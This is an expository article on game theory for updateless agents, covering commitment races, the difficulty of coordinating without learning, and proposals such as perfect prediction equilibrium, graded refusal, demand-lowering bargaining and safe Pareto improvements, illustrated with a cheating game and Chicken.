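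Both players can have good reasons for this by prior evaluation. B's threat is worth making if it prevents more than half of the cheating that would otherwise happen, and a similar condition holds for A. Let p₁ be the probability that B punishes if A is going to cheat regardless. Let p₀ be the probability that B punishes if A is flexible, meaning that A predicts B's strategy correctly and refrains only when B would punish. A's two strategies are then worth

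cheat regardless: 3(1 − p₁) = 3 − 3p₁

be flexible: 2p₀ + 3(1 − p₀) = 3 − p₀

Cheating regardless is better when p₀ > 3p₁, so A's stubbornness has to prevent more than two thirds of the punishment a flexible A would face.

Suppose A is certain that B would punish a flexible A for cheating, and 90% sure that B would give in to a stubborn one. A's expected payoff is 2.7 from cheating regardless and 2 from being flexible. Suppose also that B is certain that A would cheat if B let it pass, and 90% sure that a plan to punish would deter A. B's expected payoff is 1.8 from planning to punish and 1 from not punishing. Both players maximise their expected payoffs, so A cheats, B punishes, and both get nothing. Each was wrong about the other, and neither strategy lets the player change course after discovering the mistake.

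### Commitment races

The standard example of this danger is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or go straight. With payoffs close to those of the cheating game, it looks like this:

| | Driver 2: swerve | Driver 2: go straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: swerve** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Driver 1: go straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

In two equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In a third, each goes straight with probability 1/2, so they crash a quarter of the time and get only 1.5 each on average. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver then has to choose between swerving for 1 and crashing for 0. But if both throw out their steering wheels at once, they crash.

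In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo described a general version of this problem, which he called a commitment race. It arises among agents who judge actions purely by their expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. Such agents will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will themselves give in to any credible threat. Each therefore wants to commit before learning what the others have committed to. The first agent to commit in time does not necessarily win, because an agent can lose by working out what the other will do before making up its own mind, even if the two never meet.

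An updateless agent is in an extreme position in this race, because adopting the updateless rule is like making many commitments at once. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first came across the idea, and was later glad that he had not been able to bind himself to anything.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may not foresee and avoid the crash, because they have an incentive to commit before doing the thinking that would improve their commitments. He compares this to the centipede game, since the agents would do better as a group if they all learned more first, but each gains by stopping early.

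Even agents that only want to resist bullying can end up in conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they use different formulas for fairness. Each regards the other's demand as bullying, and neither can back down. Yudkowsky argues that sane agents would not race to make commitments, because they would not simply give in to whoever commits first.

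### Choosing without looking

An updateless agent does well against an opponent that adapts to it, because it can choose its strategy as if it moved first. Abram Demski argues in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) that this advantage disappears when two updateless agents meet. Both have to choose their strategies as if they were moving simultaneously, without seeing each other's choice.

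Players in a simultaneous game have to guess what the others will do. Ordinary players can base their guesses on experience, but an updateless agent chooses its strategy using the beliefs it had before any experience, so it is much less able to tell which equilibrium it is in. Its strategy can include responses to later evidence, but it has to choose them in advance, and the other agent is doing the same.

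Demski points out that most explanations of how players reach an equilibrium involve learning. The players may play a game many times or imagine doing so, for example by repeatedly finding the best response to the other's moves in the imagined rounds so far. Both methods turn a single game into a repeated one, which by the folk theorem can have many equilibria, including very bad ones. Learning can still help players settle on one of these equilibria, but an agent that has ruled out learning before it chooses cannot use it.

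An updateless agent also faces a conflict between choosing well and choosing first. Choosing a strategy for every possible observation is harder than choosing one action, so the agent needs more time to think. But to influence the other agent, it wants its decision to be early, simple and easy to predict. Demski describes the result as "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

An updateless agent can coordinate with itself across the branches it might have ended up in because it uses the same prior in all of them. In counterfactual mugging, it pays after tails for the sake of its reward after heads. Demski compares this to moral theories in which people choose principles behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they will be. Two different agents have no such shared prior. Their beliefs have become similar largely through experience of the same world, so they may disagree more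 if both set aside what they have learned.

Even a shared veil would not decide between (2, 2) and (3, 1) in the cheating game. Suppose A and B both choose as if they were equally likely to end up in either role. Then (2, 2) is worth 2 and (3, 1) is worth (3 + 1)/2, which is also 2, so they would still have to break the tie in the same way.

In the discussion of Demski's argument, one commenter doubted that other agents could exploit an updateless agent for thinking too much, and gave the example of a program that swerves in Chicken unless it can prove that its opponent will swerve. Another commenter replied that a human should go straight against such a program, because it could simulate the human, see that the human wouldn't swerve, and swerve itself. The first commenter accepted that this works for a human who trusts the program's proofs, in which case the program loses because it predicts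 its opponent so well.

Another reply is that no strategy is best against all agents. This is true when a game has several equilibria and the players aim for different ones, but Demski's argument still applies, because it concerns how players could come to aim for the same equilibrium.

### Different priors, clashing strategies

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on the problem, argued in 2024 that every agent in such a game faces the same trade-off. An agent that acts on what it learns about the other player can respond well and avoid a crash, but the other player can exploit this. Ignoring that information protects the agent from manipulation but risks a crash. An updateless agent uses its prior beliefs to decide which information to respond to, and Soto sees no rule for this that works well for all priors.

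Suppose each driver in Chicken chooses between committing to go straight and waiting to respond to the other. A driver who waits expects the other to go straight, so expects a payoff of 1. If a driver assigns probability g to the other giving way to a commitment, committing is worth 3g, which is better than waiting when g is above 1/3. When one driver starts with g = 0.8 and the other with g = 0.2, the first commits, the second gives way, and they get 3 and 1. If both start with 0.8, they crash. If both start with 0.2, each waits for the other, and their strategies don't determine what happens. The game's payoffs are the same in all three cases and both drivers follow the updateless rule correctly, so the results differ only because the drivers start with different values of g.

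Yudkowsky objected that updatelessness does not mean refusing to learn, since an agent can react to new information as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed but replied that the earlier self must still decide which reactions to allow, and can get this wrong. Two agents with different priors may make incompatible decisions, and he had seen no convincing argument that highly intelligent agents would end up with compatible ones.

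Greater intelligence may not help here. Soto compares the problem to playing Go against a copy of oneself, which doesn't get easier as one's skill improves, because the opponent improves too. More capable agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a little more than their share. Soto thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligent AI systems would easily avoid commitment races.

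Another commenter questioned whether updateless agents can race at all, because each agent's decision follows from its program. Calculating only shows an agent what it was always going to decide, so neither agent decides first. Soto replied that an agent doesn't know the result while it is still calculating. If it believes that being aggressive would make the other agent more likely to give in, it has a reason to be aggressive and to stop thinking before it learns otherwise.

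cousin_it, who had proposed the single-player model of updateless choice, thought that updatelessness was not to blame. In his view, decision theory cannot give people what they want from it outside such simple situations, and games with several players will not reduce to games with one. Soto largely agreed, though he expected practical solutions to work in many realistic cases.

### Dai's later assessment

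By 2023, when he published *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai had become much less confident that his theory was on the right track. He suggested that its main contribution might have been to reveal problems that few people had noticed. The problems he lists include commitment races and the difficulty of game theory for updateless agents, which he considers generally more confusing than anything agents who follow causal decision theory have to deal with. As far as he knew, nobody had definitively solved any of the problems, and most were wide open.

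One case challenges the argument that updateless agents do better. Suppose 90% of a population are updateless agents, the rest are causal agents, and nobody can tell which is which. Random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once, with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. An updateless agent expects 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 from cooperating, because the other updateless agents reason as it does and will cooperate too. If it defected, they would also defect, and it would get 1. A causal agent defects and expects 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7. The causal agents do better than the updateless ones, and would do worse if they became updateless.

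One commenter did not think this was a serious problem. A player always benefits when others wrongly believe that the player's choices match theirs, just as a person benefits from being the only one who knows how to cheat without getting caught.

Another argued that no decision theory could pick a unique best outcome in every game. In Chicken, an agent following any sensible theory swerves against a rock that always goes straight. If two agents follow the same ideal theory, their situations are symmetric, so the theory would have to treat them equally, perhaps by having them toss a coin to decide who swerves. With the payoffs above, each would then get 2 on average, while the rock gets 3 against either of them. The rock therefore does better than agents who follow the ideal theory, but nobody would call it more rational.

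Dai was not convinced that the two cases are alike, because a causal agent, unlike a rock, follows a decision theory. In the mostly updateless population, the agent seems to have a good reason to keep that theory.

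## Proposals for choosing among the remaining solutions

Updateless decision theory does not settle whether A and B should aim for (2, 2), for (3, 1) or for something in between. Several people have proposed ways to narrow the choice. Their proposals can be compared by whether a solution always exists, whether there is only one, what the players must know about each other, and what happens in the cheating game.

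### Players who want the same thing

The problem is much easier if all players have the same utility function. In 2018 cousin_it pointed out that if they all follow the set of strategies with the highest expected payoff, they are in a Nash equilibrium. If one player switches to another strategy, the resulting set can't have a higher expected payoff. Since every player receives the same payoff, nobody gains by switching alone.

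A finite game always has at least one best set of strategies. If it has several, the players have to break the tie in the same way, as Dai's two copies must.

cousin_it concluded that an agent can follow its part of s* without assuming that the others are updateless. It does still have to expect them to follow their parts. Suppose two players each choose X or Y, and both get 2 if they both choose X, 1 if they both choose Y and 0 otherwise. "Both X" is best, but a player who expects the other to choose Y should choose Y too.

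When players share a goal in a game with perfect information, backward induction already finds the best outcome, so they don't need a new theory. Nobody has a reason to make threats, because whoever moves last picks what everyone wants.

No outcome is best for both players, because A prefers (3, 1) and B prefers (2, 2). We could define a shared goal as a weighted sum of their payoffs, with weight w on A's and 1 − w on B's. Then (2, 2) is worth 2 and (3, 1) is worth 3w + (1 − w) = 1 + 2w, so (3, 1) is better if w is above 1/2 and (2, 2) is better if it is below. Equal weights give a tie, so this method selects an outcome only if we favor one player when choosing w.

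The result about equilibrium also fails when interests conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation can have the highest total payoff without being an equilibrium. cousin_it suggested extending the idea to any group of players who can jointly enforce each member's best possible payoff. A and B can't do this either, since A gets 3 only if B gets 1.

### Outcomes that survive being foreseen

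The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy proposed in 2000 that each player should assume that the others have foreseen whatever that player chooses. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy turned this into an exact procedure in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014), for finite games with perfect information, no chance moves and no ties. An outcome can be the solution only if no player who foresaw it would have made a move that prevented it.

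The procedure starts at the first decision point and uses two rules:

1. Discard an outcome if the player who moves has a different move after which every remaining outcome is better for that player. Anyone who foresaw the discarded outcome would make the other move instead. Repeat this as long as it removes anything.
2. Once every remaining outcome after one move is better for the player than all the outcomes after the other moves, the player makes that move. Discard the other moves and continue from the next decision point.

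In the cheating game, if A foresaw punishment, A would not cheat and would get 2 instead of 0, so we discard (0, 0). Cheating can now lead only to (3, 1), which A prefers to (2, 2), so A cheats and B does not punish. The perfect prediction equilibrium is (3, 1), the same outcome as in backward induction.

Fourny and colleagues work through all the games in which one player can end the game or let a second player choose between two outcomes. The players can rank the three outcomes in 18 essentially different ways. In 15 of these, including the ranking in the cheating game, the procedure agrees with backward induction.

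One of the three exceptions is a game about trust:

```
Peter ─┬─ do not trust ──────────────── (0, 0)
       │
       └─ trust ──── Mary ─┬─ cooperate ─ (1, 1)
                           │
                           └─ betray ──── (−1, 2)
```

By backward induction, Mary would betray Peter, so he doesn't trust her and both get 0. Under perfect prediction, Peter would not trust Mary if he foresaw betrayal, so we discard (−1, 2), the outcome in which he trusts her and she betrays him. Trusting her can now lead only to (1, 1), so he trusts her. Mary then cooperates, because she reasons that if she were going to betray Peter, he would have foreseen it and she would not have a decision to make. An updateless hitchhiker pays the driver for a similar reason.

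The procedure also gives a different answer from backward induction in the centipede game between Ann and Bob. Ann would stop immediately for 2 if she foresaw Bob stopping and leaving her with 1, so we discard that outcome. The other outcomes after her first move give her 3 or 4, so she continues. Bob has to continue too, and Ann stops at her next turn. Ann gets 4 and Bob gets 3, compared with 2 and 1 under backward induction.

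Fourny and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has exactly one perfect prediction equilibrium and that it is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other outcome is better for both players. Backward induction doesn't guarantee this, as the trust game shows. But a Pareto-optimal outcome can be bad for one player. Suppose Peter can stop at (1, 1) or let Mary choose between (0, 2) and (2, 0). Backward induction has Peter stop, because Mary would choose (0, 2). Under perfect prediction, we discard (0, 2), so Peter lets Mary choose and she accepts (2, 0), her worst outcome.

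An updateless Mary would not choose (2, 0) if Peter could predict her, because planning to choose it gives her 0, while planning to choose (0, 2) makes him stop and gives her 1. The Mary in a perfect prediction equilibrium also believes that Peter would have foreseen her choice, but she takes it as given that she has the move and rules out any choice that would have prevented this. The updateless Mary also considers the case in which she never gets to move. Similarly, an updateless B would plan to punish a predictor and get 2, while B gets 1 under perfect prediction. So this equilibrium does not describe updateless players, even though predicted players should keep their side of a deal under both theories.

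The outcome and all the reasoning that leads to it must be common knowledge between the players, or the players must at least believe that it is. If only Peter believes this, an ordinary Mary will betray him and he will get −1.

*Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (Fourny, 2019) extends the procedure to games with hidden or simultaneous moves. At each decision that all the remaining outcomes pass through, the extended procedure discards any outcome that gives the player making that decision less than they could guarantee by choosing differently, counting only the outcomes still in play. If there are no ties, at most one outcome survives, and sometimes none does. Any surviving outcome is then Pareto-optimal. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation survives.

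This happens in the cheating game if A and B choose their strategies at the same time, as two updateless players effectively do.

- A can guarantee 2 by refraining, and B can guarantee 1 by not punishing. We therefore discard "cheat, punish", which gives both 0.
- With that outcome gone, A can guarantee 3 by cheating, so we discard every outcome in which A refrains. B can now guarantee 2 by planning to punish, so we also discard (3, 1).

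Chicken has no solution either. Once (0, 0) is eliminated, each driver can guarantee a payoff of 3 by going straight, but no outcome gives 3 to both. Perfect prediction therefore selects a unique outcome when the players move in turn, but it can leave no outcome when both try to commit first.

### Refusing just often enough

Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) suggests that a player facing an unfair demand should accept less than its fair share only if the other player also gets less than its fair share. In his example, two players who can read each other's code play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. Suppose one player thinks 12 each is fair, but the other will agree only to a deal that gives the first player 9 and itself 14. Accepting this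 deal would reward the demand. But a deal that gives them 10 and 11 is acceptable, because the player who insisted on it could have had 12.

Yudkowsky later suggested refusing unfair offers at random. Suppose two players are dividing 10 and the responder thinks that 5 each is fair. If the proposer demands d > 5, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/d. The proposer's expected payoff is then slightly less than d × 5/d = 5, so asking for 5 would have been better.

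| Proposer demands | Responder accepts with probability just below | Responder expects just under |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5/6 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 5/7 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 5/8 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 5/9 | 0.56 |

A responder who always refused unfair demands would get nothing from proposers who make them. Graded refusal removes the incentive to make such demands but still lets the players reach a deal most of the time.

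In the cheating game, a B who considers (2, 2) fair should punish cheating with probability slightly above 1/3, so that A's expected payoff from cheating is slightly less than 2. If A cheats anyway, B gets nearly 2/3 on average instead of the 0 it would get by always punishing. Suppose B's policy reduces the probability that A cheats from q₀ to q₁. Punishing one time in three then gives B an expected payoff of 2(1 − q₁) + ⅔q₁ = 2 − 4q₁/3, compared with 2 − q₀ for never punishing. To benefit B, this threat has to prevent only a little over a quarter of the cheating that would otherwise happen, whereas a threat of certain punishment has to prevent more than half.

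Graded refusal works only if B knows A's payoffs and A knows B's probability of punishing. If an unpunished cheat were really worth 4 to A, a 1/3 chance of punishment would leave A with an average of 2.67, so A would still cheat. Subgame perfection also excludes graded refusal, as it does any other plan that gives punishment a positive probability.

The proposal gives a single answer only once we know what is fair, and Yudkowsky assumes that some definition of fairness is available. We can't define fairness as equal payoffs, because the units are arbitrary, and multiplying all of B's payoffs by 10 wouldn't change B's preferences. John Nash's bargaining solution avoids this problem by choosing the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. But A and B could disagree about what would happen without one.

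| What happens without an agreement | Nash's bargaining solution |
|---|---|
| A cheats and B punishes: (0, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Each gets what it can secure alone: (2, 1) | (2.5, 1.5) |
| They follow backward induction: (3, 1) | (3, 1) |

B will prefer the first row and A the last. Suppose B thinks (2, 2) is fair, A thinks (3, 1) is fair, and both use graded refusal. B punishes with probability 1/3 so that A gains nothing by cheating, and A cheats with probability 3/4 so that B gains nothing by holding out for (2, 2). These probabilities put them at the corner (2, 1) of the triangle of possible solutions, or slightly below it, since each refuses slightly more often than this. This is far better than the (0, 0) that results from two rigid commitments, but neither player does better than it would have by giving way.

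One commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed always choosing the corner, where each player gets what the other thinks is fair for it. Others pointed out that each player's payoff would then depend only on the other's idea of fairness, so a player could use extreme claims as threats without lowering its own payoff. Yudkowsky's version prevents this by making the other player's payoff fall a little further with each concession, so a player who exaggerates its fair share ends up with less.

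*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) gives this approach a formal basis. Each player has a set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. These sets must meet a condition which implies that a player has some response that leaves it unexploited, whatever the others do. The post proves that at least one outcome then belongs to every player's set. The players choose an outcome that no other mutually acceptable outcome improves on, although several outcomes may qualify.

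The post also shows how much a small disagreement can reduce both players' payoffs. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, full cooperation gives each player 1. Each player thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8, and for every unit it falls short of 1.1, it wants the other's payoff to drop by 0.1 from 0.8. The best outcome that both accept gives each about 0.77, which is 23% less than they would get from full cooperation.

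Graded refusal also fails to deter players who don't adjust their demands in response. An opponent may keep its demand high because it fears that backing down would invite exploitation, which is also B's reason for punishing. Dai has said he doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer into a general decision theory.

### Lowering demands over time

Players who meet repeatedly could instead learn what payoffs they can get. AI alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy outlined such a process in the discussion of *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. Her agents are infra-Bayesian, meaning their hypotheses can leave part of the world's behaviour unspecified, and they judge a strategy by the worst case a hypothesis allows. They start with the most optimistic hypothesis and move to less optimistic ones until they find one that works.

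In a game, each agent starts by demanding its highest possible payoff and gradually lowers its demand. As soon as a group of agents can guarantee all of its members' demands, the group fixes its strategy. The remaining agents continue to lower their demands until another group can do the same.

In a repeated cheating game, A would begin by demanding 3 and B by demanding 2. Their payoffs can't add up to more than 4, so at least one has to lower its demand. If both lower their demands at the same rate, they meet at (2.5, 1.5), which they can achieve by alternating between (2, 2) and (3, 1). The result is close to (3, 1) if B lowers its demand much faster, and close to (2, 2) if A does. The agents don't need to read each other's code or agree on what is fair, but they need time to learn from repeated play.

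Kosoy first said that her agents would converge to Pareto-efficient outcomes, and then corrected herself when Dai asked for details. The revised claims are more limited:

- Every agent ends up with at least what it can secure alone.
- If one outcome is best for everyone, the agents reach it.
- Two agents that lower their demands at similar rates reach an efficient outcome. If their rates are very different, they may not, and in the prisoner's dilemma they may both end up defecting.
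- With three or more agents, the outcome can be inefficient even if the game is symmetric and the agents are identical, because several incompatible groups could form and chance decides which one does.

An agent's prior beliefs affect how quickly it lowers its demands, and the agent that holds out longer tends to get more. Kosoy notes that choosing how hard to bargain is itself a game like Chicken. She accepts this dependence on priors because every prior does better in some environments than in others. Dai replies that he would find the solution unsatisfying if the choice of prior is arbitrary.

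*Infra-Bayesian haggling*, which explains the idea at greater length, says that two-player games typically, but not always, lead to efficient outcomes. It describes the argument as an informal sketch in a toy model whose hypotheses involve no randomness. The proposal is therefore much less well established than perfect prediction equilibrium, for which there are proofs. But the proposal's agents can learn about each other while they bargain, whereas Demski criticized updateless agents for having to choose their strategies before learning anything.

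### Making a clash less costly

The players could also leave their dispute unresolved and reduce the damage if their commitments clash. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer called such arrangements safe Pareto improvements. Let p be the programs that the players would originally have used, and let f be a rule that changes them. Then f is a safe Pareto improvement if

u_i(f(p)) ≥ u_i(p) for every player i and every p in the range considered.

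The change is "safe" because no player ends up worse off than under the original programs, whatever those were. The players therefore don't have to agree on how likely each program is or which outcome is fair.

In the cheating game, the obvious outcome to replace is the clash in which A cheats and B punishes. The players could use what the literature calls renegotiation programs:

1. If the other program does not renegotiate, follow the original strategy.
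2. If it does, still follow the original strategy unless the result would be "cheat, punish".
3. In that case, propose a replacement for (0, 0), and carry it out if both programs propose the same one.

A and B now have to agree on the replacement. B would not want A to get more than 2 from a clash, because then the threat of punishment would no longer deter A. A would not want B to get more than 1, because then B would do better by resisting a stubborn A than by giving in. The best replacement within both limits is (2, 1).

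*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies when players would choose to join such an arrangement. Oesterheld and Conitzer developed the idea for players without probabilistic beliefs about how their representatives would play, while this paper considers players who have such beliefs and maximise expected payoff. Under its conditions, every player prefers to take part, and nobody is worse off than if they had fully given in to the others' demands. In the cheating game, A gets 2 and B gets 1 by giving in, so this guarantee also leads to (2, 1).

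However, a less harmful clash can make the players more demanding. With (2, 1) as the replacement, planning to punish is worth 2(1 − q₁) + q₁ = 2 − q₁ to B, compared with 2 − q₀ for not punishing, so the threat is now worth making if it prevents any cheating. Similarly, cheating regardless of B's plans used to benefit A only if it prevented more than two thirds of the punishment that a flexible A would face, and now it benefits A if it prevents any. An A who would have refrained may therefore start to cheat, leaving B with 1 instead of 2. The arrangement is safe for any given pair of strategies, but it can still hurt B by changing which strategies the players choose.

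A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation in London, suggests that players will join only if doing so doesn't encourage the others to ask for more. It considers two ways to make this precise. The first requires a player's demands to be the same whether or not the other side takes part, and the second requires them to be the same whether or not the player expects the other side to take part. The Center describes both definitions as provisional and hasn't decided whether the second condition is necessary.

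The agenda also describes two other kinds of safe improvement. A player can adopt a surrogate goal and respond to threats against something harmless as if they were against something it really cares about. The other side then has a reason to threaten the harmless thing instead, and much less is lost if it carries out the threat. In a formal version that Nathaniel Sauerberg and Oesterheld proposed in 2026, the players first agree how to translate each result of a "token game" into an outcome of the real game, then play the token game. A and B could play out their conflict in a token version of the cheating game, translate a clash into (2, 1) and leave the other results unchanged.

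The Center thinks that surrogate goals arguably work only if players adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. It expects AI systems that can make binding commitments to use safe improvements by default, but worries that they or their overseers might rule out the option by mistake. The agenda also counts a resolution to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment, so an agent that adopts the theory too early could lose the chance to use safe improvements, unless its prior beliefs already favour strategies that leave room for them.
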